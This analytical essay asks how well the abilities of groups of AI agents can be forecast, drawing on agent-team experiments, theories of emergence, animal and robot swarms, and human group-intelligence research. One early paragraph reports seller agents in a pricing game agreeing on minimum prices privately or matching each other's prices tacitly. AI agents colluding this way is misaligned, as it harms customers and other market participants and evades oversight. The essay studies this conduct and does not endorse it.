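# Predicting the capabilities of collective AI systems

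## What it means to predict the abilities of a group of AI agents

A collective AI system is a group of AI programs that exchange messages or share work. Companies already run such groups, ranging from a handful of programs to a thousand or more, to search the web, write software, look for security flaws and check mathematical proofs. Hammond, Chan and colleagues pointed out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that developers nevertheless build and test their systems in isolation. People disagree about whether anyone can tell beforehand what a group will be able to do. They disagree partly about facts and partly about words, since "ability", "predict" and "emergent" each have several meanings, and the meaning can change in the course of an argument.

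### Agents and the ways of joining them

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, usually with tools such as a code runner or web access. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write text. The agent picks a tool, reads the result, and repeats until it treats the task as done. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

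A collective is a set of agents whose results depend on one another through messages, shared files or divided work. A thousand agents that each answer a separate question and never see one another's output are not a collective, even if one company owns them all.

The most common arrangement is a lead agent with helpers. Suppose a user asks Anthropic's research system for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The lead agent writes and saves a plan, then splits the question among several helpers, giving each one part of the list and a description of the output it should return. Each helper searches the web separately and sends back a condensed result. The lead agent looks for gaps, starts more helpers if it finds any, and passes the collected findings to another agent that matches each statement to a source. A single agent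 running one search at a time failed to find the answer to this question. The lead agent assigns tasks only in writing, so the results depend heavily on its wording. When an early version told its helpers only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

Agents can also work as equals. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which 45 agents with identical instructions looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents reviewed each other's findings on a shared forum. No agent gave orders, though a separate agent decided which reported flaws were real and new.

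Another kind of collective consists of agents with different owners, or at least different interests, that meet on a network or in a market. The same Anthropic study put between three and eight sellers into a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the sellers had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they read each other's prices off a public board and matched them to the penny. The sellers without a private channel exchanged no messages, but they still count as a collective because each one's result depended on what the others did.

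### Capability, behaviour and hindsight

A capability is what a system can achieve on a specified kind of task under specified conditions, whether or not it ever does so. Behaviour is what the system does in a given setting.

Someone who cannot predict a system's behaviour may still be able to predict its capability quite well. *Vingean uncertainty*, an Arbital encyclopedia article on reasoning about smarter minds, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted each of its moves, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. They could not play that well, but they knew that the program selected moves that lead to wins, and the stronger they made it, the more confident they could be that it would win. The article's title refers to this combination of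 uncertainty about the moves and confidence about the outcome.

It can also be possible to predict what most agents in a group will do without knowing what the group can achieve. When Anthropic had 30 agents build a computer game together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Someone who had first tried the job with one agent would have had a good chance of guessing what most of the others would do, but would not have learned whether the group could make a game worth playing.

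The words "under stated conditions" matter more for groups than for single agents, because a group's abilities depend heavily on how its members share and coordinate their work. In September 2026, Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that went unproved for over 350 years until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. The work took 11 days and involved 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, earlier attempts had failed because agents lost track of the state of the work and repeated what others had done. The laboratory credits the success to a platform that kept every statement in one shared tree and recorded which proofs relied on which. Whether a group of agents could produce the proof therefore depended on whether they had this shared record.

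Explaining a result afterwards is different from predicting behaviour or capability. An engineer with full logs can often work out, step by step, why a group succeeded, but even a correct explanation is not evidence that anyone could have predicted the result.

### What the group adds

To say that a group has an ability its members lack, one needs something to compare it with. The solo baseline is the result of one agent on the same task. The comparison is fair only at matched compute, which means giving the solo agent and the group the same total amount of computation. The collective gain is then the group's result minus the solo baseline:

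collective gain = R_group(C) − R_solo(C)

Here R is the result on the task and C is the total computation, the same in both terms. The gain can be negative.

Published comparisons often do not hold the amount of computation fixed. Anthropic reported that its research system, with a stronger model leading and weaker ones helping, beat the stronger model working alone by 90.2% on an internal test. It also reported that single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat does, and groups about 15 times as many. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and their number is a rough measure of computation. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. A good part of the 90.2% improvement may therefore come from using more computation, but how much cannot be determined from the published figures.

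The search for security flaws is more informative. Anthropic compared the 45 agents on the forum with agents of the same model that worked independently, each on its own section of the code. The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and the group found 266 using 27 million. At the independent agents' rate, 27 million tokens would have found about 87 flaws, so the group seems to have found three times as many for the same number of tokens. However, roughly half of the group's finds were outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. Inside those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Choosing where to look is arguably part of what a group is good at, but a fair comparison would then have let the independent agents choose too.

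### What a claim of unpredictability has to fix

A claim about how predictable a group of AI agents is becomes testable once it specifies what is to be predicted, from what information, by whom, and how far ahead. Without those details, "Nobody can predict what these systems will do" is too vague to be right or wrong.

The easiest thing to predict is a group's score on a named task, such as the number of flaws that 45 agents will find in 15 projects with a given number of tokens. It is harder to predict the group size at which an ability appears, such as how many agents are needed to finish a job that smaller groups always abandon. It is hardest to predict an ability that nobody has listed, because the forecaster must first think of it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that, for single language models, people cannot predict capabilities they never thought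 to measure.

The accuracy of a forecast can depend heavily on whether the forecaster has seen only single agents, smaller groups, or a trial run of the whole system. For the flaw-hunting group, the natural forecast from the independent agents alone was the 87 worked out above, about a third of the true figure. But the group kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so someone who had watched the first few million tokens could have extrapolated the final total fairly easily.

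The observer is the person or team making the prediction, with stated information, tools and time. An observer could be an unaided person reading a description of the system, or a person with good theory. Much of the useful theory rests on coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few summary quantities and ignoring the detail beneath them. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose an extreme version: treating a whole group as a single agent with a single goal whenever doing so successfully predicts what the group does. Mean-field theory predicts a population by letting each member respond to the average state of those around it. In a market with a thousand sellers, one would model how one seller reacts to the average price instead of tracking how every seller reacts to every other.

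Observers may also have AI help. The argument about Deep Blue allows for machine help, since Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says only that the programmer of a superhuman chess program gives up predicting its exact moves "without machine aid". A claim about what humans cannot foresee needs to specify whether they may use computers and, now, other AI agents.

A prediction can fail even when it looks only a short distance ahead and comes from an observer close to the work. The Russian technology site iXBT described a second attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, with one lead agent and 999 helpers, in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). One of the agents had put the chance of completing the hardest part at under 1%. The lead agent later assigned about 750 helpers to that part, and they split it into 2,418 subtasks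 and proved it before the 29th hour of the run. It is unclear how much this miss shows, because the estimate may have assumed far fewer helpers than the lead agent eventually assigned.

Over longer periods, the agents change. In the game-building experiments, Anthropic found that groups of its older models wrote conflicting code, most of which never entered the shared program. Some newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only the most recent model, Sonnet 5, worked on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. Even a careful study of the oldest groups would have given a forecaster poor grounds for predicting how the newest would behave.

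### Three meanings of "emergent"

People who doubt that prediction is possible usually say that the abilities of groups are emergent. In the broadest sense this means only that the whole has a property that its parts lack. Hammond and colleagues define emergent behaviours as those that a complex entity exhibits and that none of its parts exhibits when viewed individually, and they exclude mere accumulation. Their standard case is the termite mound, which a colony can build and a single termite cannot. Emergence of this kind is everywhere. CSET quotes the philosopher Mark Bedau, who called it "the rule rather than the exception", and adds in a footnote that a whole can be very hard to predict from its parts without being impossible to predict. (Some philosophers also define a "strong" emergence that does imply impossibility. CSET sets it aside as irrelevant to neural networks, and nothing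 about groups of agents obviously calls for it.)

Weak emergence, a narrower notion associated with Bedau, is a property of the whole that follows from the parts but can be derived only by simulating them. Langton's ant is an example. The ant is a dot that moves on a grid of black and white squares. When it lands on a white square it paints the square black and turns right, and when it lands on a black square it paints it white and turns left. After many thousands of moves it starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip that runs off in one direction for ever. The rules completely determine this behaviour, but people discovered it by running them. A forecaster facing weak emergence therefore has to simulate the system, which helps if the simulation takes less time or fewer resources than running the real system, but is of little use if the only adequate simulation is the real system itself.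 Computational irreducibility, a related idea in the theory of computation, applies to processes that no shortcut can speed up.

The remaining sense includes the observer in the definition. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, a companion to their 1999 article "Design, Observation, Surprise!", Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test with three conditions. First, a designer builds the system by describing local interactions in one language. Second, an observer who fully knows the design describes the running system's behavior in another language. Third, the link between the local interactions and the behavior is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised. They compared this to the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell it from a human.

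A system can therefore stop being emergent without changing. Simulated birds that follow three steering rules (avoid crowding, match your neighbours' heading, stay near them) counted as a clear case of emergence in 1987, when they first flowed around obstacles like a real flock. Ronald and colleagues thought the birds might no longer qualify, because computer graphics had made such behaviour familiar. They also thought a careful experimenter would want to write down expectations before the run. Otherwise, a result may be called surprising only because nobody had thought about it beforehand.

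Some writers also use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly in single models as developers make them larger, which is a separate matter.

A property can be emergent and still predictable. Consider a small robot with two behaviours, one that steers it away from obstacles and one that steers it towards walls. When both are on, the robot follows the wall at a steady distance. The AI researcher Luc Steels called this emergent because neither behaviour senses or uses the distance to the wall, and because describing what the robot does requires a new category. Ronald and colleagues agreed with this description but wouldn't call the wall-following emergent, because anyone who knows the two behaviours can readily work out what they will do together. The disagreement is only about the word, since Steels's definition doesn't rule out predicting the wall-following in advance.

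### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that no human could anticipate the abilities of a large collective. Read literally, it covers every prediction target, all information short of a full run, every human observer with any tools, and any distance ahead. It is so broad that a record of forecasts that beat chance on real groups would be enough to undermine it, even if many other forecasts failed. One unaided person's failure to foresee one result would barely support it. Its defenders can narrow it to abilities that nobody had listed and observers who have no help. The narrower claim is much more plausible, but unlike the strong one, it gives no reason to stop forecasting.

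The weak claim is that tests of single agents are not enough. Hammond and colleagues make this claim when they warn that a population of models and tools might do something that one model alone does not, such as manipulating a person into acting. The claim also applies to abilities that are lost in a group, and they ran a small experiment on such a loss. They trained one driving model on American rules, where cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull over to the left. Pairs of untrained models failed to clear the road in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. Testing either model alone, among drivers who shared its convention, would probably have revealed no problem. But anyone who knew both conventions could have predicted the blocked road before the first simulation, so the weak claim can be true of a group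 even when the strong claim is false.

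## Arguments from ants, brains and civilisations

Large groups of capable AI agents are new, so people who doubt that anyone can predict them often argue from older examples. A termite does not understand the mound it helps build, a neuron understands nothing, and an ape cannot understand a city. People who use these examples expect a similar gap between AI agents and the groups they form, or between those groups and the humans watching them.

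The analogies tend to confuse what a group's members can foresee with what an outside observer can. An observer may be able to predict what the group will do even when its members can't. The forecasters here can usually watch the whole group, read its messages and run it again. An argument that establishes only the members' ignorance therefore has no bearing on whether these forecasters can predict the group's behaviour.

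### Termites and ants

Harvard SEAS's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* (2014) describes how millions of termites on the plains of Namibia build an eight-foot mound of soil that ventilates their underground nest. Construction takes about a year, and many of the builders die before it is finished. According to the Wyss Institute's version of the same release, the termites coordinate by stigmergy, which means that each one reacts to the changes others have made to their surroundings. A termite can therefore respond to fresh soil without a message from the termite that left it.

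Hammond and colleagues, whose standard case of emergence is the mound, also mention ant colonies that build bridges. To support the strong claim, which goes further than they do, the argument has to run like this:

1. No single termite can build a mound or has any conception of one.
2. A colony of termites builds mounds.
3. AI agents stand to their group as termites stand to their colony.

Conclusion: a group of AI agents will have abilities that nobody can foresee.

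The premises about termites are true. The comparison with AI agents is open to doubt, and Hammond and colleagues themselves call discussion of emergence among advanced agents "quite speculative". But even if all three premises hold, all that follows is that a group of agents may do things its members cannot. The word "nobody" appears for the first time in the conclusion. A termite's ignorance says nothing about an entomologist's. An entomologist who has studied other colonies of the same species can say roughly what the next one will build without tracking a single insect. (Someone who had only ever seen one termite in a jar would do much worse, which is a fact about what that person has seen.)

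Hammond and colleagues define emergent behaviours without referring to prediction, but a few paragraphs later they write that emergent properties are hard to predict from individual components "by definition".

Their examples from AI are more useful than the termites. In one hypothetical case, a narrow system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third synthesises chemicals. Joined together, they could form an automated loop that designs dangerous compounds, which none of them could do alone. Another example is actor-critic algorithms, a standard method in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards. One component chooses actions without looking ahead, another only scores how well things are going, and together they learn to plan over long periods. These are good reasons to test combinations, but Hammond and colleagues foresaw the chemistry loop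 by thinking about what each tool does, and engineers pair actors with critics on purpose. A writer can only list combinations that somebody has already thought of, so such examples don't show how many others people have missed.

### Robots that build like termites

A swarm of simple builders can produce a foreseeable result. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) called predicting a group's results from its members' rules "a key open challenge", and said that people understand the inverse problem, finding rules that produce a chosen result, even less well. It then solved the inverse problem for one kind of construction.

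A user supplies a design for a structure made of square bricks. A program called a compiler flattens the design into a ground plan, labels each square with the height of its finished stack, and sets a one-way direction for robots to travel between each pair of neighbouring squares. A robot can climb only one brick at a time and cannot force a brick into a gap between two others, so every row has to grow outwards from one point and the routes may not form a loop. The compiler tries directions one row at a time and backtracks whenever it creates a loop or strands a square. It either finds a workable plan or establishes that none exists.

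Every robot then receives the same plan and the same short set of rules. It fetches a brick, follows the edge of the structure to the entrance, climbs on and moves in the permitted directions. Write h for the present height of a stack and H for its final height, with a subscript 0 for the square where the robot stands. Its rules allow it to add a brick there only if:

- h₀ < H₀, so the stack is still too low;
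- every square with a street leading in is already taller than h₀ or has reached its final height;
- every square with a street leading out has height h₀, unless the finished design puts a step of more than one brick between the two.

If all three conditions hold, the robot moves one square forward and places the brick on the square it has just left. It has no information about how many other robots are working or what they have done, beyond what it can sense in the neighbouring stacks.

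Werfel and colleagues proved that any number of robots following these rules will complete the structure. They showed that robots never build a cliff that blocks their own route, never leave a gap too tight for a brick, and never get in each other's way. The robots could then get stuck only if the rules forbade every remaining brick. In that case, each unfinished square would be blocked by an unfinished neighbour, which would be blocked by another, and so on. Two neighbours can never block each other, so this chain cannot double back, and because the streets contain no loops, it has to end. Nothing blocks the last square in the chain, so a robot can add a brick there, which contradicts the assumption that every brick was forbidden.

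Nobody can predict the order in which the robots will lay the bricks. In separate simulations, they laid them in different sequences and produced the same building. As with Deep Blue, the individual moves were uncertain and the outcome was known, but here the designers had a proof. They also wrote rules for structures whose final shape is partly random, such as branching paths where a robot at the end of a path turns left or right with a set probability. Nobody could predict the exact shape of those structures, but the designers could still guarantee that the robots would never get stuck.

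The proof covers idealised robots. The physical system had three robots and 48 bricks. In one test, a single robot built a three-brick staircase ten times over four hours. It aligned itself on top of a brick in 341 of 342 attempts, but a person had to put it back on the ground and reset it six times, including once because of dust on a sensor and once because it had fallen off the structure.

Hammond and colleagues cite these robots as a demonstration of emergent collective capability, but the example doesn't quite fit, because the rules work for any number of robots, including one. In principle, a single robot can build whatever the team can, only more slowly. The bigger limitation for forecasting is that Werfel and colleagues derived the rules from the structure they wanted, whereas developers train language models on text and feedback and have no comparable way to work back from the result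 they want a group to produce. The robots therefore show that an outcome can be foreseeable even with local rules and no leader, but they don't provide a method for predicting what groups of language-model agents will do.

### Neurons and brains

The brain is a more flattering comparison for AI because intelligence itself emerges from its parts. McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, argue that every intelligence appears to consist of parts, connected in ways that let the whole solve problems at a higher scale. A brain can understand a sentence even though none of its neurons can. By analogy, a large enough group of AI agents might have a kind of intelligence that none of its members has.

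A neuron's inability to predict what its brain will do is even weaker evidence about what outsiders can predict than a termite's inability to predict what its colony will do. People routinely forecast what brains can do without knowing anything about neurons. A teacher with last year's marks, for example, can guess this year's fairly well. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) concede that neuroscience and our everyday understanding of other minds let us predict the abilities of animals with brains, but they say we have "no mature science" for predicting the goals and competence of other kinds of systems.

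The teacher's forecast is a kind of coarse-graining. It works because the teacher has seen many pupils, so the same method would not have helped anyone forecast what the first brain could do. Groups of AI agents fall between these two cases. A developer can run the same group a hundred times and learn how it performs, but the next model may behave differently in a group.

The gap between individual and group is also smaller for AI agents than for neurons. A single neuron can do almost none of what a brain does, so its performance alone is not a meaningful baseline. A single AI agent can already read, plan and write software, and with more time it might have done much of what a group achieves. Studying one agent therefore provides far more relevant evidence about a group than studying one neuron provides about a brain.

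Studying the parts can still mislead us about the whole. *Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023) gives the example of keratocytes, a type of skin cell. In an electric field, fragments of these cells move one way and whole cells move the other, so a forecast based on the fragments would predict the opposite of what whole cells do. This is good support for the weak claim, but anyone who has watched one whole cell would have good grounds for predicting how the next one will move.

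### Anderson's "More Is Different"

The physicist Philip Anderson's argument in *More Is Different* (1972) applies to outside observers, even very able ones. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to work out the rest of the world from them. He wrote that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear", and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

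Anderson's simplest example is a series of molecules. Ammonia has a nitrogen atom on one side of three hydrogen atoms, like the tip of a pyramid. The nitrogen can pass to the other side by quantum tunnelling, which turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second, so over time the nitrogen is on each side equally often. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has seen it flip at a measurable rate, though in theory it should. When a living thing makes a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms, the molecule twists in one direction and stays that way. Anderson called this broken symmetry, because the molecule has a fixed handedness even though the laws governing it are the same for left and right.

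Superconductivity, in which some materials carry electric current without resistance, is his most striking example. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it 30 years before they did so. They had already observed it too, so they were failing to explain even a known phenomenon.

Someone defending the strong claim could argue that if physicists took 30 years to understand a piece of metal, nobody will work out what a million interacting agents can do. I think this is a better argument than the one from termites, but the article does not fully support it. The physicists did eventually succeed, and their theory then helped them find new things. Anderson said that Brian Josephson would probably not have discovered the effect named after him, a current that flows between superconductors, without understanding the broken symmetry involved. Anderson also described the regularity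 of crystals as appearing "suddenly and unpredictably", but noted that it allowed scientists in the mid-19th century to work out the crystals' patterns with simple reasoning and some observation. People can therefore use the new laws at each level to make predictions.

Anderson was also wary of extending his argument to societies. He wrote that the way complexity appears in simple physical systems may have no useful parallel in cultural and biological ones, beyond the general point that taking a system apart is easier than putting it together. AI groups are arguably closer to cultural systems. His argument still supports a warning against forecasts that rest only on detailed knowledge of one agent.

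### Levin's surprises

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, argues that composite systems have aims and abilities that surprise even the people who made them. He uses "aim" to mean only a state that a system tends to reach despite obstacles, as a thermostat brings a room to a set temperature. One of his examples is frog skin, whose cells form a flat outer layer in the animal. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (Bongard and Levin, 2023) describes how the same cells, taken out of the frog with their genes unaltered, gather into small balls called xenobots, which move around by themselves and assemble loose cells into copies of themselves.

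Surprising behaviour in living cells could reflect hidden machinery, because cells are complicated, so Zhang and colleagues wanted a system without any. They adapted three textbook methods for sorting a list of numbers so that each number moved according to its own comparisons with others, rather than having one program rearrange the list. In lists of 100 numbers, they mixed two methods at random. Every mixture sorted the list completely. During sorting, numbers using the same method tended to cluster, although the rules for moving a number took no account of which method the others used. The share of numbers with a neighbour using the same method started at 0.5 and rose to 0.72 in one mixture before the final order broke up the groups.

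Anyone who had measured the methods' speeds beforehand could have guessed that this clustering would occur, although Zhang and colleagues wrote that it could not be predicted because none of the methods refers to it. They later guessed that numbers using a faster method reach their places first and so end up side by side. To check, they used lists with many repeated values, where clusters can survive to the end. The clustering lasted in the two mixtures that combined a fast method with a slow one, but peaked early in the mixture of two methods with similar speeds. The effect is also modest, since chance alone produced peaks between 0.57 and 0.65 when the two "methods" were identical.

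The abilities of the mixed lists held fewer surprises than their behaviour. Averaging the number of swaps that each method needs on its own gives a simple forecast for a mixture:

| Mixture | Forecast from the average | Actual swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and insertion | 2,466 | 2,476 |
| Bubble and selection | 1,772 | 1,741 |
| Insertion and selection | 1,789 | 1,535 |

The forecast is almost exact for two mixtures and about 17% too high for the third. An observer who had not anticipated the clustering could still have predicted that the lists would get sorted and roughly how long it would take.

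Levin's laboratory work includes successful predictions. Kriegman, Blackiston, Levin and Bongard (2020) used a computer to design small bodies that would crawl across a dish, in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*. The program started with random arrangements of passive tissue and contracting muscle, simulated each one, discarded the slow ones and varied the rest. The team then built six copies of one design from frog cells, and the copies moved in the direction the simulation had predicted. Both the simulated and the real bodies covered much less distance when turned upside down. The simulations also predicted some group behaviour, such as two bodies colliding, sticking together, circling each other a few times and separating.

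The simulations also missed some abilities of the living bodies. The real heart-muscle cells coordinated their contractions, which the model had treated as random, and damaged bodies closed their own wounds. An earlier round overestimated how well the bodies would move. Its simulated designs spent 47% of each stride off the ground, while the living bodies never left the surface of the dish. Kriegman and colleagues used such discrepancies to inform the next round of designs.

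Zhang and colleagues' conclusion is more cautious than the strong claim. They warn that simple, transparent systems "can lull us into a false sense that we understand their capabilities", and they call for experiments. Experiments on the whole system give forecasters data to extrapolate from.

### Apes looking at a city

The ape analogy differs from the others because the ape is outside the thing it fails to understand, as a human forecaster is. The ape is also less able than what it observes. The AI researcher Stuart Russell uses a version called the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019), mainly to ask whether people could keep control of more intelligent machines. Applied to prediction, the argument is that apes cannot foresee what human civilisation will do, and a large AI group will exceed humans by about as much as civilisation exceeds apes, so humans will not be able to foresee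 what the group will do.

This argument doesn't have the kind of gap the termite argument has, but it depends almost entirely on the premise that the two differences in ability are comparable. There are several reasons to doubt that, at least for now.

An ape cannot ask what human groups will be able to make, because it has no word for a bridge or a vaccine and no way to record a guess and check it later. People can make and check such predictions about AI groups, even when the work is beyond most people. Hardly anyone could follow every step of a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but mathematicians could choose that theorem as the target before the agents started and use a proof checker to find out whether they had succeeded. People also share a language with the agents, can read their messages, and can stop a run and repeat it with one thing changed.

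It is also unclear what the comparison should measure. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, point out that intelligence has many dimensions and that human intelligence is already collective. A human forecaster can use libraries, statistics, computers and other AI agents, so a fair comparison would set the AI group against a forecaster who has all of these.

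The argument also applies to a single agent. A chimpanzee watching one engineer draw a bridge learns no more about the bridge than a chimpanzee watching a construction company. If the observer fails to understand because of the gap in ability, people would also fail to understand one very capable agent, and the number of agents hardly matters.

The analogy is more convincing for abilities that nobody has listed. An ape has no idea of a moon landing, so it can't estimate the chance of one, and people may lack ideas in the same way. The premise could also become true later, if AI systems keep improving faster than the tools people use to study them. Forecasters could then ask AI agents for help, but they would need to know whether to trust the answers.

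The argument seems better to me if the ape is replaced with a human of 50,000 years ago, whose brain was much like ours, because this avoids the doubtful premise. That person would not have foreseen writing, courts or steam engines either, even though civilisation consists of people no cleverer than they were. They would have failed because these developments were far in the future and there was no earlier civilisation to learn from. This is a serious problem for forecasts about AI societies decades from now, but a much smaller one for forecasts of what a thousand copies of an existing model can do next month.

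### Will AI groups follow the human pattern?

Evans and colleagues think that groups of AIs will develop much as human societies did. They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from joining minds in a new way, without any improvement to the individual brain. Primate intelligence increased with the size of the social group. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then coordinated people for longer than any one person could take part. They infer that the next leap will come from societies of AI agents and people rather than from a single giant mind.

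They also offer evidence from AI. Some of them had found that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, produce something like a debate between different points of view, even though developers had rewarded the models only for correct answers. Prompting for more of this conversation improved accuracy on hard problems. This is evidence that discussion helps reasoning, but it comes from inside single models and does not show that separate agents gain as much from talking to each other.

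One of their historical examples repeats the termite mistake if a reader takes it as an argument about prediction. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, they write, did not understand what the system did for the wider economy, and the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. Perhaps so. But the scribe was a part of the system, and a modern economic historian can explain what he could not. Evans and colleagues don't claim that AI societies are unforeseeable. They recommend a century of research on teams, hierarchies and institutions as a source of blueprints for AI groups, and a blueprint is only useful if someone can say roughly what the finished thing will do. (How well that research predicts the performance of human groups is a question for measurement.)

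In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. They reason from firms, markets and research institutes. A research institute can take on problems too broad for any one scholar, and a market can combine knowledge that no single trader has. Similarly, agents could pass each task to whichever of them has the right skill or tool. Tomašev and colleagues trace the idea to Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that superintelligent capabilities were more likely to come from many AI services, each with a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent.

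Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent plans the work, another finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and another runs code to analyse trends. The planner then writes the summary. They describe financial analysis as a capability that no single agent in the group has, though it is easy to predict from the list of skills. It would be more worrying if agents scattered across a network acquired general abilities without anyone planning it or noticing at first. Tomašev and colleagues think this could happen gradually, or suddenly if someone introduces a better system for distributing tasks. They therefore propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups can complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. This tracking would amount to a forecasting programme, but it has not been tested.

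AI groups differ from firms in ways that could help or hurt them. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can exchange information very quickly, and that one coordinator could deal with every member directly, without layers of management. They also note that agents may be copies of one model, and count this as an advantage because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. But copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, and Hammond and colleagues list this similarity as a risk. It is unclear from the analogy with firms which effect is larger.

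*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) argues that a focus on individual models has led people to significantly underestimate what systems of agents can do. If that were reliably true, forecasters could improve their predictions by raising their estimates.

The network scientist Petter Holme (2026) doubts that the direction is known. His blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, written that March, is a friendly reply to Evans and colleagues. He says that human groups show collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and he gives the diminishing returns of academic science as a sign that collective intelligence does not simply keep growing with scale. Perhaps, he suggests, a surplus of intelligence over stupidity brought humanity to its present state of knowledge, which people then fed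 into AI, and the two now roughly cancel out. In that case, groups of agents would reach the same limit as humans have.

Holme says nobody knows which story is true, and he suggests that people stop arguing from analogies with human society, including his own. Today's agents resemble people because they learned from human writing, but developers may optimise later ones for other things, and the comparison would then lose its basis. His alternative story has no more evidence behind it than the optimistic one, and the mathematics AI systems have produced since September does not suggest that they have hit a wall. Still, both stories start from the same human history, which is not evidence for one over the other.

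### How much an analogy can establish

One good example is enough to show that something is possible. Brains show that a whole can understand things even when its parts don't, and Werfel's robots show that people can sometimes guarantee what a leaderless group will build.

Estimating a probability from past cases requires more than one case and a reason for choosing them. Human societies have produced science and industry, but nearly every social species has lived in groups for its whole history without producing either. The estimate therefore depends on whether AI agents should be compared with human societies or with all social species, which is disputed.

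The analogies are even less informative about group size. A termite mound takes millions of builders and a robot's staircase takes one, but neither number helps predict how many language-model agents a task needs. Physicists can compare how fast Anderson's molecules, ammonia and its heavier relatives, flip because they have a theory of these molecules and have measured several of them. Forecasters would likewise have to measure groups of agents of different sizes and find a theory that fits the measurements before they could say how many agents a task needs.

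## How well members' ability predicts a human group's ability

Psychologists have measured small human groups for decades, so with people, unlike with termites, we can check how well tests of the members predict the group's results. The published answers range from hardly at all to almost perfectly, and much of the disagreement goes back to one article from 2010.

### A general factor for groups

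People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency in a single number called general intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) examined whether groups show the same tendency.

In the first study, people took individual intelligence tests and were randomly assigned to 40 groups of three. Each group worked together for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation over limited resources. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer, to test whether the earlier scores predicted performance on a separate task. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design problem.

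The analysis starts from correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Its square is the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for. To extract a general factor, researchers put all the groups' scores on a common scale, correlate every task with every other, and look for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the total variation as possible. That weighted sum is the factor. If every pair of k tasks had the same positive correlation r, it would capture this share:

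share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If five tasks were unrelated, the first factor would explain 20% of the variance in groups' scores, so 20% is the baseline. The five tasks in Woolley and colleagues' first study had an average correlation of 0.28. If every pair of tasks had that correlation, the first factor would explain 42%. Woolley and colleagues reported 43%, with 18% for the next factor. In their second study, the figures were 44% and 20%. They called the first factor c, for collective intelligence.

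In the first study, a group's c correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers, while its members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18. The gap was narrower on the design problem in the second study, where the correlations were 0.28 for c and 0.18 for average intelligence, according to *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), a review of the later research. Across both studies, c correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with the intelligence of the cleverest member.

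Other measures predicted c somewhat better. Groups had a higher c if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and a lower c if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher (0.23), largely because women did better on the eyes test. Motivation, satisfaction and group cohesion did not predict c.

These are small samples for such conclusions. The first study found a correlation of 0.19 between average intelligence and c in 40 groups, which is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.47. Woolley and colleagues also gave the design problem to 63 people working alone. Individual intelligence correlated with the result at 0.33 for these people, against 0.18 in groups. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so it is little evidence that working in a group weakens the link.

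### The dispute over individual intelligence

Bates and Gupta (2016) came to the opposite conclusion in *Smart groups of smart people*. Across three studies with 312 people, individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, a correlation of about 0.9. They found a strong general factor in the groups' scores, but thought it reflected only the members' own intelligence.

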